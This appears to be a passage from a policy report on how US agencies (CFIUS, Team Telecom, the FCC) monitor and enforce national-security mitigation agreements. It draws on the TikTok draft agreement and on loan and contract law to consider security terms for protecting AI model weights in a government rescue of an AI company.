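CFIUS generally reserves these letters for first offenses that were accidental, limited in scope and unlikely to harm national security. In its four examples, one company did not file a mandatory declaration on time, another failed to confine protected information to a separate network, a third violated an order by transferring assets to a foreign-controlled company, and a fourth failed to prevent unauthorized access to restricted intellectual property.

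The last example is the closest to a theft of model weights. CFIUS does not reveal what the property was, who gained access to it or whether they copied it. The letter may well have been reasonable, since a contractor who briefly opened the wrong folder would deserve a milder response than a rival who downloaded its contents. But the example shows that unauthorized access to protected technology does not automatically lead to a fine, even when the agreement forbids it.

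GAO obtained the number of letters but left it out of its public report because the Treasury considered it sensitive. Treasury officials said that most violations have been minor or technical, such as a missed reporting deadline. They also admitted that they had trouble counting violations, since agencies kept records differently and a single report from a company could describe several violations or none. As a result, the officials had no reliable total, and nobody outside the government can calculate what share of known violations leads to a fine.

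For serious violations, the agencies can act before they decide on a penalty. In one case, Defense Department officials said they had the company bring in an outside auditor to determine how much damage was done, and asked the company to preserve its records. A similar response would help after a suspected theft of weights, because investigators would need the access logs to learn what had left the network.

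### The Jupiter Systems suit

Suirui, a Chinese company, bought Jupiter Systems, an American maker of video display equipment, in 2020. In July 2025, President Trump ordered Suirui to sell Jupiter within 120 days. The Justice Department took the matter to federal court in Washington on February 9, 2026.

*In First For DOJ, Action Signals New CFIUS Enforcement Era* (Dasgupta, 2026) describes the filing as the Justice Department's first of its kind. Dechert cites the president's order and the court action as evidence of tougher enforcement against companies with Chinese ties.

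The suit shows that the government will go to court when an investor does not comply. But it concerns a presidential order to sell a company, which is simpler to enforce than a mitigation agreement because it is clear whether the investor has sold. In a suit over an AI company's security, the judge might have to decide whether the company had taken adequate precautions, with experts on each side. The government was also discouragingly slow. Suirui had owned Jupiter for about five years before the president acted, and the government took another seven months to sue.

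### How often inspectors visit

CFIUS reports that its monitoring agencies made 40 site visits in 2025. They made 79 in 2024, according to a legal summary on Mondaq. The number of agreements and conditions hardly changed.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Agreements and conditions in force at year's end | 242 | 234 |
| Site visits | 79 | 40 |
| Agreements per visit | 3.1 | 5.9 |
| Agreements terminated | 25 | 23 |
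| Fines | 5 | None disclosed |

If the agencies visited every company in turn, they would make a visit under each agreement about once every six years at the 2025 rate and about once every three years at the 2024 rate. The three-year interval matches what Treasury officials had told GAO about many of their agreements, although the officials believed that visits should generally happen at least once a year.

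The average does not show how often the agencies inspect the most dangerous cases. Officials decide which companies to visit based on the type of risk, the complexity of the agreement and the company's past conduct. A complicated agreement may require several visits a year, while a simple promise to keep supplying a product may need none. Some agreements only cover the period until a company abandons its deal. The average also leaves out the work of security officers, monitors and auditors, who may be at the company every day, and it does not measure how thorough the visits were.

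Lapses in government funding account for part of the fall. CFIUS reports that they paused the deadlines on active cases for more than 120 days and that its agencies faced considerable staff shortages. Even if all 120 days fell in 2025 and prevented every visit, the agencies would have made visits at a rate of about 60 a year during the rest of the time. That is a quarter below the 2024 figure, so the lapses probably do not explain the whole decline.

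The absence of published fines for 2025, after the surge of 2023 and 2024, is harder to interpret because some penalties may not be public yet. The Treasury sometimes delays publication to protect a company's identity, and in June 2023 officials told GAO about fines they had not yet published. In 2025 CFIUS issued two formal findings of noncompliance, both about the duty to file rather than a mitigation agreement, and it was still investigating other possible violations.

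An AI developer can train and replace several models between visits that are three or six years apart. The agencies' general practice would leave long gaps, so an agreement on model weights would need a fixed minimum number of inspections or an outside monitor with continuous access.

### Too few staff and slow decisions

GAO interviewed officials at the five agencies that do most of the monitoring, and three of the five said they lacked the resources to meet demand or to do more. The Defense Department wanted each case officer to handle no more than 15 agreements, but each handled about 27. It also aimed to make one or two visits per agreement each year but could not. The Energy Department sometimes declined to lead the monitoring of an agreement in its own field because another agency had more staff.

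Hiring was slow, partly because of security clearances, and the work was also getting harder. Defense officials said that agreements to guarantee supplies take relatively little work, since checking one may only require confirming that a company still makes the product. Agreements on data and information security contain more measures and take more effort, as would an agreement on model weights.

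Staff shortages can weaken an agreement without anyone breaking it. Defense officials told GAO that if they miss a deadline for reviewing a company's nominees, policies or plans, they risk losing the chance to reject them. The work is heaviest just after signing, when the company submits them all together. After a hurried rescue, officials would have to review an AI company's security plans while the company was in turmoil.

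GAO also found that CFIUS had trouble agreeing on punishment. The monitoring agencies can negotiate a remediation plan themselves, but a fine requires consensus among all the members, and CFIUS had no written procedure for reaching it. Its public guidelines explain which facts matter, but do not set a timetable, name the officials who must agree, or provide a way to settle disputes. Officials said the resulting negotiations had strained their resources and delayed action against violators.

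Requiring consensus protects companies from a single overzealous agency, but it also gives each member a veto. The members have different missions, so a department that wants to attract investment may view a fine differently from one concerned with espionage.

GAO made five recommendations in April 2024, and the Treasury accepted them all. By January 2026, GAO listed three as implemented:

- The Treasury wrote down what it wanted its larger monitoring staff to achieve, and set a target caseload.
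- The committee adopted a procedure for changing and ending agreements, with a review of each one every two years.
- The agencies began to meet twice a year to coordinate their staffing.

The other two recommendations were still open. The first, which GAO had marked as a priority, called for a written, committee-wide procedure for enforcement decisions. The Treasury had drafted one and asked the other members for comments by April 2025, but they had not agreed on a final version. The second called for a proper analysis of whether the Treasury had enough monitoring and enforcement staff. In *Priority Open Recommendations* (2026), a June letter to the Treasury secretary, GAO counted 28 priority recommendations still open at the department and singled out fraud, cybersecurity and financial management.

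The committee thus adopted a procedure for ending agreements before it had one for penalizing breaches. CFIUS still imposed record fines in 2024, so it can act without a penalty procedure when its members agree. The lack of one matters more when they disagree, because a member that opposes a fine can let the discussion drag on.

In 2025 the Treasury set up an Office of Research and Analysis, staffed by scientists, engineers and data specialists who could help judge an AI developer's defenses. Their stated job, however, is to investigate and review foreign investments, and CFIUS does not mention a role for them in checking compliance afterwards.

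### The policy against open-ended agreements

On February 21, 2025, the White House issued the America First Investment Policy, promising to welcome investment from allies and restrict it from foreign adversaries. It also told the government to stop using complex, open-ended mitigation agreements. Companies should receive concrete tasks that they can finish by a set time, rather than "perpetual and expensive compliance obligations", as quoted by the law firm A&O Shearman.

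There is a reasonable case for time-limited mitigation agreements. Every agreement without an end date adds permanently to the agencies' workload, and some continue after the original danger has passed. If CFIUS closed those, its officers could spend more time on the others. A finite task is also easier to check, because an inspector can confirm that a company has sold a subsidiary or replaced software and then close the file.

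Lawyers differ on how much has changed. Debevoise wrote in September 2025 that any effect on CFIUS might not be apparent until the annual report for 2025 or later. The 2025 report has since come out, and A&O Shearman notes that CFIUS terminated slightly fewer agreements in 2025 than in 2024, despite the policy.

Terminations are an imperfect test of the policy because it is mainly about the kind of agreement CFIUS should use, and it could change new agreements without ending many old ones. The evidence on new agreements is mixed. CFIUS adopted mitigation measures for 25 notices in 2025, as many as in 2024. Some of the measures it lists for 2025 have a natural end, such as the sale of a business or a guarantee of supplies for a defined period. Others, including annual reports, independent audits and limits on access to technology, continue for as long as the agreement does. Because the agreements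 are confidential, outsiders cannot count how many now have an end date.

Monitoring has not improved as hoped. In 2025, the number of agreements fell by eight and site visits fell by 39.

### Team Telecom's record

Team Telecom's oversight was weakest before it had formal rules. In June 2020 the Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations reported that, for almost two decades, the FCC and Team Telecom had barely supervised three Chinese state-owned telephone companies operating in the United States. Team Telecom had held a security agreement with China Telecom Americas since 2007 but had visited the company only twice. China Unicom's American subsidiary had no security agreement at all.

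The inquiry shows the risk of leaving agreements unchecked. China Telecom Americas had made the necessary promises in writing, but Team Telecom lacked the staff and formal authority to check whether the company kept them. The executive order issued during the inquiry formalized Team Telecom as a committee, but did not by itself guarantee regular inspections.

The eventual penalty was severe. In October 2021, the FCC revoked China Telecom Americas' authorization and gave the company 60 days to stop the services concerned. One of its reasons was its finding that the company had willfully broken two of the five promises in its 2007 letter. A federal appeals court upheld the decision in December 2022. By then the company had lost much of its American business, but the revocation had come 14 years after the letter.

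Most breaches do not justify closing a company, and the penalty for a lesser one can be very small. In January 2026 the satellite operator Marlink agreed to pay $175,000 to settle the FCC case over its unvetted foreign employees. There were at least 186 of them, so the settlement was at most about $940 per employee, which may be less than it would have cost to handle the paperwork properly. A payment that small does little to deter a large company.

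The settlement does not prove that any of the 186 employees misused their access, and a small fine may suit a failure that caused no known harm. But vetting is meant to stop the wrong person before any harm occurs. If an AI company gave one unvetted employee access to its weights, the potential loss would far exceed a fine of $940. A rescue agreement would need penalties between a token payment and the closure of the business, large enough to matter to the company even if nothing leaked.

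## What happened when an agreement was drafted to guard an algorithm and its source code?

In August 2022 the video app TikTok and its Chinese parent, ByteDance, sent CFIUS a draft national security agreement meant to keep the Chinese government away from Americans' data and from the software that chooses their videos. The U.S. government never signed it. TikTok later went to court, and a redacted copy of the draft became public in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Joint Appendix Volume I* (2024), a collection of papers from the case.

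The draft is the closest precedent for an agreement to protect an AI model. It defines TikTok's recommendation engine to include the "statistical weights and parameters" of its machine-learning models. But the companies wrote this version, so it shows what they would accept rather than what the government wanted.

### From a forced sale to a draft

ByteDance bought Musical.ly, a video app with American users, in 2017 and relaunched TikTok in the United States the next year. CFIUS began asking questions in 2019. In July 2020 it told ByteDance that it had found no mitigation terms that would resolve its concerns, and in August President Trump ordered ByteDance to sell the assets behind TikTok's American service.

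The idea of using an outside technology company as a guard dates from the weeks after that order. Axios' *Scoop* (2020) described a term sheet under which Oracle, an American software and cloud company, would review TikTok's source code and every update. The US government would approve the board of TikTok's American business, and the board would include a security director.

That plan stalled, and ByteDance challenged the order in court. In February 2021 the court paused the case so that the Biden administration could negotiate. TikTok counted at least 14 meetings or calls, nine written presentations and 15 email exchanges before it submitted its last draft, which was 90 pages long according to the Dayton Daily News. By then, the two sides had negotiated for eighteen months without reaching an agreement.

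### A subsidiary that answers to the government

The draft gave ByteDance 180 days to set up TikTok U.S. Data Security, a subsidiary that would control American users' data and be primarily responsible for compliance. TikTok had already created it in July 2022, according to Lawfare. The subsidiary would have separate offices in the United States, and ByteDance could not try to influence its management except where the agreement allowed.

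Three security directors would make up the subsidiary's entire board. Each had to be a US citizen with no other nationality and no past or present ties to ByteDance. The monitoring agencies had 21 days to object to a nominee. The directors would owe their duties only to the agencies and the subsidiary, and would put US national security ahead of the subsidiary's interests. ByteDance would need the agencies' written non-objection to remove a director, but the agencies could have one removed within two days for serious failings. These terms are much stronger than Consolidated's, which let the company fire its security officer and explain afterwards.

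ByteDance kept considerable power as the ultimate owner. The board needed the shareholder's consent to enter a new line of business, sell the company's assets, borrow more than 5 percent of its annual operating budget or change the fees in its contract with Oracle.

The draft also required ByteDance to give the subsidiary "sufficient financial resources", and the subsidiary to warn the agencies if it ran short. Such a promise would mean little from a failing AI company, because it depends on the parent's finances. Another clause, which required the companies to put money in escrow every year to pay an independent code inspector, would work better in a rescue. A government lender could set aside the whole security budget in the same way, before the company spent the loan on something else.

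### How Oracle would inspect the code

Oracle would host the American version of TikTok in its cloud and inspect the software that ByteDance continued to write. The process had four steps:

1. ByteDance copies its source code, and every change to it, to a secure facility called a Dedicated Transparency Center, where Oracle can read it.
2. Oracle's engineers search the code for malicious instructions and security weaknesses, using automated tools and their own reading.
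3. Oracle and the security subsidiary compile the code, which means turning it into a program that a computer can run. ByteDance may not do this itself.
4. Oracle digitally signs an inventory of the program's components. The platform may run only code that has a signed inventory.

Compiling matters because a company could otherwise show inspectors one version of its code and release another. Oracle would also deliver the finished app to the app stores, as CyberScoop reported, so that people's phones would run the code Oracle had read.

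Oracle had to finish inspecting an update to the phone app before users received it, but it could inspect new code for the servers behind the app up to 30 days after the code went live. The delay would have let TikTok fix and improve its service quickly, but a malicious change could have run for a month before anyone checked it. At an AI company, such a change could copy the weights out of the company on its first day.

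The draft also required the first full inspection to be finished within 180 days after the subsidiary began work. Since ByteDance had 180 days to set up the subsidiary, the inspection might not have ended until about a year after signing. Oracle could block updates that would delay the inspection. If Oracle found malicious code, it had to tell the monitoring agencies before it told ByteDance.

The draft agreement allowed the subsidiary to train the recommendation engine only in Oracle's cloud, and required Oracle to test whether the engine worked as its documentation described. Inspectors could not base a finding against TikTok solely on the videos that users saw, because a machine-learning system can produce odd results without tampering. This limit was fair to TikTok, but it would have made subtle manipulation harder to prove.

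### What could still reach ByteDance

The draft used the same broad definition of access as the Consolidated letter. It then sorted the data of American users into three classes:

- **Protected data** included names, passwords, private messages, viewing habits and locations, even after TikTok had removed the details that identified a person. ByteDance could not have it except under special protocols.
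- **Excepted data** included business and engineering statistics, some shopping records and information that let the American service work with TikTok elsewhere. ByteDance could receive it.
- **Public data** included videos and comments that users had chosen to publish. ByteDance could receive this too.

Oracle would monitor all traffic between the American platform and ByteDance's other systems. It would have to block unexpected traffic and report suspicious cases within a day.

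A third-party monitor could attend every board meeting but not vote, and would receive the board's papers and Oracle's reports. Oracle would appoint technology officers if the agencies did not object, and those officers would have one day to report an actual or potential violation. ByteDance could not interfere with Oracle's conversations with the government or insist on knowing about them.

### The power to suspend TikTok

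Oracle could suspend the service if ByteDance refused to fix its code. The subsidiary, Oracle, the monitor or the agencies could request a change needed for compliance, and ByteDance had three days to respond. If it refused or failed to make the change, Oracle would look for another way to secure the platform. If there was none, Oracle would give two to four days' notice before cutting off users' access to all or part of the service. ByteDance could prevent this by fixing the problem or getting a waiver from the agencies. A majority of the security directors could also overrule Oracle, but had to explain why in writing.

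The agreement would also have given the government a separate power to order a temporary stop, which TikTok called a "kill switch". According to TikTok's witness, officials could have used it if the company ran code that Oracle had not reviewed or broke the rules on protected data. A stop would have been quick and would have cost the company far more than a typical CFIUS fine. But the power covered only certain breaches, and officials would first have had to find out about them.

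### Why the government refused to sign

The Department of Justice (2024) later argued in court that the draft was inadequate. A senior official who had taken part in the talks said the most fundamental reason was that ByteDance would still have too much control. The official said that some American data would flow to China, that ByteDance executives could still direct the American business and would stay in close contact with TikTok's American managers, and that ByteDance would go on developing the source code, partly in China. Members of Congress had similarly objected, in a letter on the House Armed Services Committee's website, that the draft did not appear to make ByteDance give up its algorithm.

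Officials did not trust ByteDance or the new subsidiary to comply in good faith. They predicted that the subsidiary's staff would not resist ByteDance's demands, even if the staff knew that the Chinese government was behind those demands. A board of cleared Americans would not have removed this risk, because engineers and managers below the board would do the daily work.

The amount of code was another obstacle. Government lawyers put it at about two billion lines and told the courts that Oracle expected a review to take three years. The draft allowed 180 days, and ByteDance would keep changing the code during the review. The government doubted that Oracle could review the code adequately, despite its "considerable resources". Even a perfect inspection would not have satisfied officials, who believed that China could influence users through commercial features that would look harmless in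 the code.

Finally, the government said it had neither the visibility nor the resources to monitor compliance, and so could not deter violations. This is the most serious objection for anyone hoping to reuse the draft, because its penalties and its provision for suspending the service depended on somebody noticing a breach. Oracle and the monitor would have done much of the monitoring, but the government would have had little ability to check their work. It was already short of staff to monitor simpler agreements.

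Parts of the government's evidence are classified, so outsiders cannot fully judge these fears. The government based its case on what ByteDance might do under Chinese pressure and did not need to prove that the company had already manipulated content in the United States.

### TikTok's replies

TikTok answered that Oracle could shorten the review with standard industry methods and that removing identifying details would protect users' data. It said no other CFIUS mitigation agreement had a remedy of the same magnitude as the kill switch. Its lawyers also complained that CFIUS had stopped substantive negotiations after receiving the August 2022 draft.

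By its own account, the company carried out parts of the plan voluntarily. By mid-2022 it was sending all new protected data from American users to Oracle's cloud, although it kept temporary backups on its own servers until October. TikTok told Maryland legislators in 2023 that Oracle had begun reviewing the app's code in August 2022. In a timeline it gave them the next year, TikTok said Oracle began reviewing the entire code in July 2023. If both dates are right, Oracle had been reviewing code for almost a year before it began reviewing all of it. That somewhat supports the government's doubts about a 180-day inspection, although Oracle was not working to the draft's deadline.

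These voluntary steps also had an obvious weakness. Without a signed agreement, TikTok could abandon them without facing the penalties in the draft.

### What the courts decided

After rejecting the draft, the Biden administration asked Congress for a law. The act that President Biden signed on April 24, 2024 barred app stores and hosting companies from supporting TikTok after January 19, 2025, unless ByteDance sold it. TikTok argued that the act violated the First Amendment because the draft agreement offered a milder solution. Under the strictest First Amendment test, a restriction on speech can fail if a milder measure would work as well or almost as well.

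The Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia rejected the argument on December 6, 2024, assuming that the strictest test applied. It found that TikTok and the government mostly agreed about what the draft contained but disagreed about whether it would be enough. The court treated that as a question of judgment and, because it concerned national security, gave great weight to the views of officials who had studied the proposal for more than two years. It added that government oversight of a communications platform's daily operations would raise its own First Amendment problems.

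On January 17, 2025, the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law as it applied to TikTok, relying on the government's interest in keeping Americans' data from China. The Court used a less demanding test that did not require Congress to choose the mildest measure available, so the existence of the draft agreement did not make the law invalid.

Neither court decided whether Oracle could have found malicious code or whether the subsidiary would have resisted ByteDance. The rulings let the government refuse an agreement it thinks it cannot police. That is useful to a lender deciding whether to accept a company's promises, but the rulings are much weaker evidence that such an agreement would fail in practice.

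### The joint venture

President Trump repeatedly postponed enforcement of the law while his administration arranged a sale. In September 2025 he declared that a planned deal met the law's requirements, and the deal closed on January 22, 2026. It put TikTok's American operations into a joint venture in which Oracle, the private equity firm Silver Lake and the Abu Dhabi investment company MGX each own 15 percent. ByteDance kept 19.9 percent, just below the 20 percent stake that would by itself make the venture Chinese-controlled under the law.

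Many of the venture's security terms resemble those in the draft. Its security partner, Oracle, reviews the source code and stores American users' data and the recommendation algorithm in its cloud. The venture retrains the algorithm on American data and decides which content to remove. Its seven-member board has an American majority.

The largest change is in ownership and control, the government's main objection to the draft. But ByteDance still has a role. It reportedly licenses the algorithm to the venture, and TikTok's global business still handles advertising and online shopping in the United States. Under the 2024 law, a sale must end any "operational relationship" with ByteDance, including cooperation on the algorithm, but the president decides whether a deal does so.

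The draft would have barred Oracle from acquiring shares in the TikTok companies, so that it would have no reason to overlook a problem. Oracle now owns part of the business whose security it checks, so it has more to lose from a scandal, but also from an expensive fix or a suspension of the service.

### How TikTok's code differs from model weights

Model weights would be easier to protect than TikTok's source code in one important way. An agreement would mainly have to stop a known set of files from leaving, whereas Oracle had to look for hidden dangers in a constant stream of code from a company the government distrusted. The AI company can limit who may copy the files and log every attempt. It also has no need to send them to a foreign parent, so a ban on exporting them could have very few exceptions, while TikTok's draft needed long lists of data that could go to ByteDance.

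The difference is smaller in daily operation. An AI company uses its weights all day on many machines to answer customers. Its engineers also load them for testing and further training, and each new version of a model creates more files to protect. The surrounding software changes constantly, and one bad update could switch off the logs or send out the weights in small pieces. Inspectors would therefore still have to check code, but they could concentrate on the programs that can reach the weights. That should be a much smaller job than reading two billion lines, provided the company has kept those programs separate from the rest.

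The draft's clauses would also need a different aim to protect model weights. They addressed the risk that ByteDance might manipulate the recommendation engine, and left ByteDance with the exclusive right to alter its code. They did not try to keep the algorithm secret from ByteDance, which had written it. An agreement on weights would have to restrict the developer's own engineers, who need the model for their work and may resent being slowed down.

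Finding an equivalent of Oracle could also be difficult. The obvious candidates are the large cloud companies, but Amazon and Google own shares in Anthropic, and Microsoft owns part of OpenAI. The draft's ban on financial ties would prevent a developer's investors from inspecting it. A rescue agreement could let such an investor host the weights and hire an unconnected firm to check the security.

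An American AI company would not be subject to Chinese law, so the government would have less reason to fear that its managers were taking orders from a foreign state. The government would still need to detect breaches, and it would have to act sooner than with TikTok, because suspending an AI service after a theft would leave the thief with a working copy. Suspending TikTok would have stopped further harm from the app. The more useful emergency power would let officials or the outside inspector immediately freeze all transfers of the weights on suspicion alone.

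## What legal power could bind a company that has no foreign buyer?

ByteDance had to negotiate with CFIUS because it was a foreign company that had bought an American business, and the president could order it to sell. An American AI company that borrows from the Treasury would not be in that position. The government could still write security terms into the loan, much as CFIUS relied on contracts before 2007, but a contract alone has weak penalties and may not survive bankruptcy. A statute would fix most of those weaknesses if Congress passed it before the crisis.

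### Why CFIUS cannot simply take the case

According to GAO, CFIUS can set mitigation terms to clear a transaction, to limit the danger from a completed deal while the review continues, or to arrange the end of a deal that the parties abandon. All three uses require a covered transaction. A loan from the US government to an American company is not one, because no foreign person acquires anything.

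The other legal tests would also cause trouble.

| What CFIUS must find | Foreign purchase of an AI company | Rescue with US public money alone |
|---|---|---|
| There is a covered transaction with a foreign person | Yes | No |
| The risk arises from that transaction | Yes, if the buyer could reach or misuse the weights | Doubtful, because thieves wanted the weights before the rescue |
| Other laws do not deal adequately with the risk | Depends on the risk | Doubtful for foreign sales if export controls already cover them |
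| The terms will resolve the risk, and the government can verify and enforce them | Depends on the terms | Depends on the terms |

Even if officials could point to a foreign shareholder, they would still have to meet the second test, because CFIUS may only mitigate a risk "arising from a covered transaction". The risk that a foreign spy agency will try to steal a company's weights exists whether or not the Treasury lends the company money. The rescue might even reduce that risk by keeping the security staff employed.

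A failed foreign bid could let CFIUS bind an AI company temporarily. A company in trouble may well look for a foreign buyer before it asks for public money. If the parties filed with CFIUS and then dropped the deal, the committee could set conditions for the withdrawal. GAO notes that it did so in 2022 for five of the 87 notices that parties withdrew after an investigation had begun, and adopted agreements in three other abandoned cases. But most terms for uncleared deals have a defined end, such as the date when the parties have fully abandoned the transaction, or need less monitoring, so they would be a poor basis for protecting weights over several years.

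### No licence to run an AI company

Team Telecom can set terms without a sale because the company must have a communications licence. An AI developer needs no comparable federal licence to train a model or sell access to it, so it could refuse security terms without losing its right to operate. The nearest equivalent to a licence is the review of new models under Executive Order 14409, which the Office of Senator Mark Warner's *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026) describes as voluntary.

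The AI developer xAI is a partial exception because it belongs to the rocket and satellite company SpaceX. SpaceX reported acquiring spectrum licences from EchoStar in its *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before it went public. The FCC could try to attach conditions about model weights to such a licence, but it would have to explain how they relate to radio communications. It would have no similar leverage over a company that only develops AI.

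### Foreign money as a trigger for CFIUS

CFIUS could have jurisdiction if a foreign investor joined the rescue. This is plausible because foreign funds already own shares in the leading American AI developers. SoftBank Group's *Completion of Additional $22.5 Billion Investment in OpenAI* (2025) put the Japanese technology investor's stake in OpenAI at about 11 percent. Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, GIC, and the American firm Coatue led a $30 billion investment in Anthropic (GIC, 2026).

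Gulf investors are also prominent. Semafor's *UAE ups pre-IPO stake in Anthropic* (2026) reports that the Abu Dhabi fund MGX owns part of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. MGX's chairman is the United Arab Emirates' national security adviser. Qatar's sovereign fund, QIA, has invested in Anthropic and xAI, and the Saudi-backed company HUMAIN has invested in xAI.

| US company | Foreign investors | Publicly known CFIUS review |
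|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | SoftBank, MGX | None |
| Anthropic | GIC, MGX, QIA | None |
| xAI, now part of SpaceX | MGX, QIA, HUMAIN | None |
| Cerebras, an AI chipmaker | G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company | Resolved in March 2025 |

CFIUS keeps filings confidential, so it may have reviewed the developers' investors without leaving a public record. SoftBank knows the process, since its purchase of DigitalBridge, an American firm that invests in data centers, needs approval from CFIUS and the FCC, according to MLex's *SoftBank, DigitalBridge will require US CFIUS, FERC, FCC approvals* (2025).

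Some of the investments may also fall outside the committee's powers. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company owned by the founders will hold 50.1 percent of the general shareholder vote, and an independent trust will choose most of the directors. Many of Anthropic's business partners hold non-voting shares. At SpaceX, Elon Musk expected to hold about 82 percent of the votes after the share sale. A foreign fund could therefore invest billions in either company without gaining control.

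CFIUS can review some of these minority stakes, but only if the investor gets more than a financial return, such as a board seat, access to nonpublic technical information, or a say in important decisions about sensitive technology or data.

The Cerebras case shows how much such details can matter. G42 accounted for more than 80 percent of the chipmaker's revenue and had agreed to buy $335 million of its shares. NBC Miami reports that the companies notified CFIUS of a sale of voting shares, then switched to non-voting shares and withdrew the notice. According to AGBI (2025), a Gulf business publication, they argued that CFIUS had no reason to review non-voting shares, but the committee's scrutiny continued for months and delayed Cerebras's planned public offering. Bloomberg Law's *Chipmaker Cerebras Says US Signs Off on UAE Tie Ahead of IPO* (2025) reports that Cerebras said on March 31,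 2025, that it had resolved "all open issues" with CFIUS.

CFIUS's jurisdiction over a foreign rescuer would also depend on the form of the financing. A purchase of shares with a board seat would probably give CFIUS jurisdiction. An ordinary loan usually would not, although CFIUS can consider one when a default is imminent and the lender might take control of the business.

CFIUS might be able to act on an old foreign investment instead of waiting for a new one. GAO explains that any member agency can start a review of an unreported covered transaction, however old. In 2022 the committee formally considered 84 unreported deals and asked the parties to file in 11 cases. If a failing AI company had a foreign shareholder whose investment CFIUS could have reviewed but never cleared, the committee could open a case and impose interim conditions. This might be the fastest way to bring the company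 under CFIUS oversight. It would also alarm foreign investors, who would suspect the government of using an old investment as a pretext.

Either way, the terms would have to address the danger from that investor. Many of those terms would also protect the weights from other people. A limit on sales to unrelated foreign customers would be harder to justify. The agreement could also be short-lived, because the agencies must end, phase out or amend it once the threat no longer requires mitigation. The company could buy out its foreign shareholder and then ask to be released from the agreement.

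Treasury policy may also make this route less useful. The Congressional Research Service notes that Treasury proposed a Known Investor Program in 2026, which may simplify filing for foreign investors that use CFIUS often. Democratic staff of the Senate Banking Committee say the UAE lobbied for faster approvals before the program's pilot began in May 2025. Funds like MGX, the most likely foreign partners in a rescue, could benefit.

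### Security terms in the rescue contract

The government can obtain security promises without a covered transaction if it controls something a company wants. AGBI reports that G42 had to sign a national security agreement with the United States and cut ties with the Chinese company Huawei before Microsoft could invest $1.5 billion in it. This deal was the reverse of a CFIUS case, since an American company was investing in a foreign one.

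CFIUS's own history is a closer precedent. The 1988 law let the president block a foreign purchase, but Treasury officials told GAO that it did not authorize mitigation agreements. CFIUS made them anyway, relying on the government's general power to enter into contracts until Congress gave it express authority in 2007. A government rescue lender could use the same power to require a security officer, inspections and limits on access.

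That history is weak evidence of whether a contract alone would deter a breach. Only about five agreements were in force at the end of 2000, and the companies that signed them knew the president could block their deals. CFIUS imposed its first published fine in 2018, long after it had stopped depending on contract law.

Withholding money is a lender's equivalent of the power to block a deal. The Treasury could pay out a loan in stages, releasing each instalment only after an outside auditor confirmed that the company had met a security deadline. After the last instalment, the Treasury would have to rely on the remedies courts allow for a broken contract.

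The usual remedy for a breach of contract is compensation for the resulting loss. This works badly for model weights, since the main harm from a theft would be to national security and the lender could not easily put a price on it. The parties can agree on a sum in advance, but an American court will enforce it only if it is a reasonable estimate of the likely loss rather than a punishment.

The Supreme Court applied that rule against the government in 1947. The food company Priebe & Sons had sold the government dried eggs under a contract that set damages if the eggs were not inspected and ready by a certain date. The eggs were inspected late but delivered on time. The Court held that the clause was an unenforceable penalty because the late inspection could not have caused the government any loss. A $50 million charge for a late security audit could fail for the same reason if the weights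 had stayed secure. CFIUS's civil penalties do not have this problem because Congress authorized them as punishment.

To reduce the risk that a court finds a penalty, a loan could carry a lower interest rate for as long as the auditor certifies the company's security. The company would then lose a discount if it failed certification. The lender could also reserve the right to stop further payments to the company or demand early repayment. Courts usually accept such terms in commercial loans, although a very large increase in the interest rate might still look like a penalty.

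A court can also order a company to keep its promise. Judges do this when money would be an inadequate remedy, as it would be if someone copied the model. As with a CFIUS injunction, an order forbidding a particular sale would be much easier to enforce than an order to maintain good security for five years. The contract should therefore contain specific prohibitions, such as a ban on moving the weights to any server not on an approved list.

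Contract law has little effect on outsiders, so it would give the government no power to fine a customer who helped the company evade the agreement. But the False Claims Act would make lying to the lender expensive. Anyone who knowingly makes a false claim for federal money can owe three times the government's loss plus penalties. The Justice Department has used the act against contractors with poor cybersecurity, including Raytheon, which joined in an $8.4 million settlement in 2025. A rescue lender could require a signed security certificate with each request for money. The act would not punish a company that described its security honestly and still suffered a theft.

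Buying shares would not automatically give the government more control than making a loan would. The 5 percent stake OpenAI discussed would not let the government decide how the company guards its servers. At Anthropic, even if the government bought every ordinary voting share, it would have less than half of the general vote.

The government would do better to hold a special share that required the company to get the government's consent before selling or exporting its weights. U.S. Steel's charter gives the government such a share. A veto in the charter is stronger than a promise in a loan agreement because a court may hold that a corporate act violating the charter is void.

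### Limits on what the government can demand

Officials can attach only the terms that their legal authority allows. In 2008 the Federal Reserve demanded almost 80 percent of the insurer AIG in return for an emergency loan. In 2015 a federal judge agreed with a large AIG shareholder that the Federal Reserve had no power to require this, but awarded no damages. Two years later an appeals court threw out the ruling, holding that the claim belonged to AIG, and left the Federal Reserve's authority unsettled. An AI company could similarly argue that a law on emergency lending does not let the lender run the company's cybersecurity.

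The lender could reasonably answer that the weights may be the borrower's most valuable property, and that their value as collateral falls if someone steals them. Banks commonly require borrowers to insure and maintain a mortgaged building. This answer is weaker for a term that forbids a profitable foreign licence, because the extra revenue could help the company repay.

The Constitution also limits conditions on public money. In 2013 the Supreme Court struck down a rule that groups receiving federal money to fight AIDS must adopt a policy opposing prostitution. The Court held that the government may decide what its money pays for but may not use the money to control the recipient's speech outside the program.

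Rules on passwords, server access and background checks should survive a free-speech objection. A ban on publishing research or releasing weights to the public is less certain to survive one, because a federal appeals court has recognized computer source code as speech. Courts have not settled whether weights deserve the same protection. The government could lower the risk by limiting the ban to models it has found dangerous and by not regulating the company's opinions or its models' political answers.

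### A statute that comes before the money

Congress could remove many of these doubts by setting the security terms in the law that authorizes the rescue. The law could create civil penalties that a court would not have to treat as compensation. It could also let inspectors demand documents, let an agency freeze a transfer of weights, and bind anyone who later bought the company.

The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, which pays companies to build chip factories in the United States, already restricts some technology deals by American businesses. A company that takes a grant must agree not to license certain sensitive technologies to a "foreign entity of concern", a category that includes firms under Chinese government control. If it knowingly breaks that agreement, it must repay the full grant. The rule applies even if the company has no foreign owner.

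Having to repay the loan would deter an AI company less if a foreign buyer offered more for the weights than the government had lent. A rescue statute should therefore allow a penalty larger than the loan. Congress should also restrict officials' power to waive the terms. When the government took a stake in Intel in 2025, the company announced that the deal would eliminate clawback provisions on $2.2 billion of earlier grants.

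The main weakness of this route is that Congress might have only a weekend to act. It could instead pass a standing law now, barring any federal body from lending to, guaranteeing or buying shares in a large AI developer without a security agreement. Opponents of a rescue could support such a law without endorsing public money for the industry. They might still refuse, because a law that sets the terms of a rescue can make a rescue seem more acceptable.

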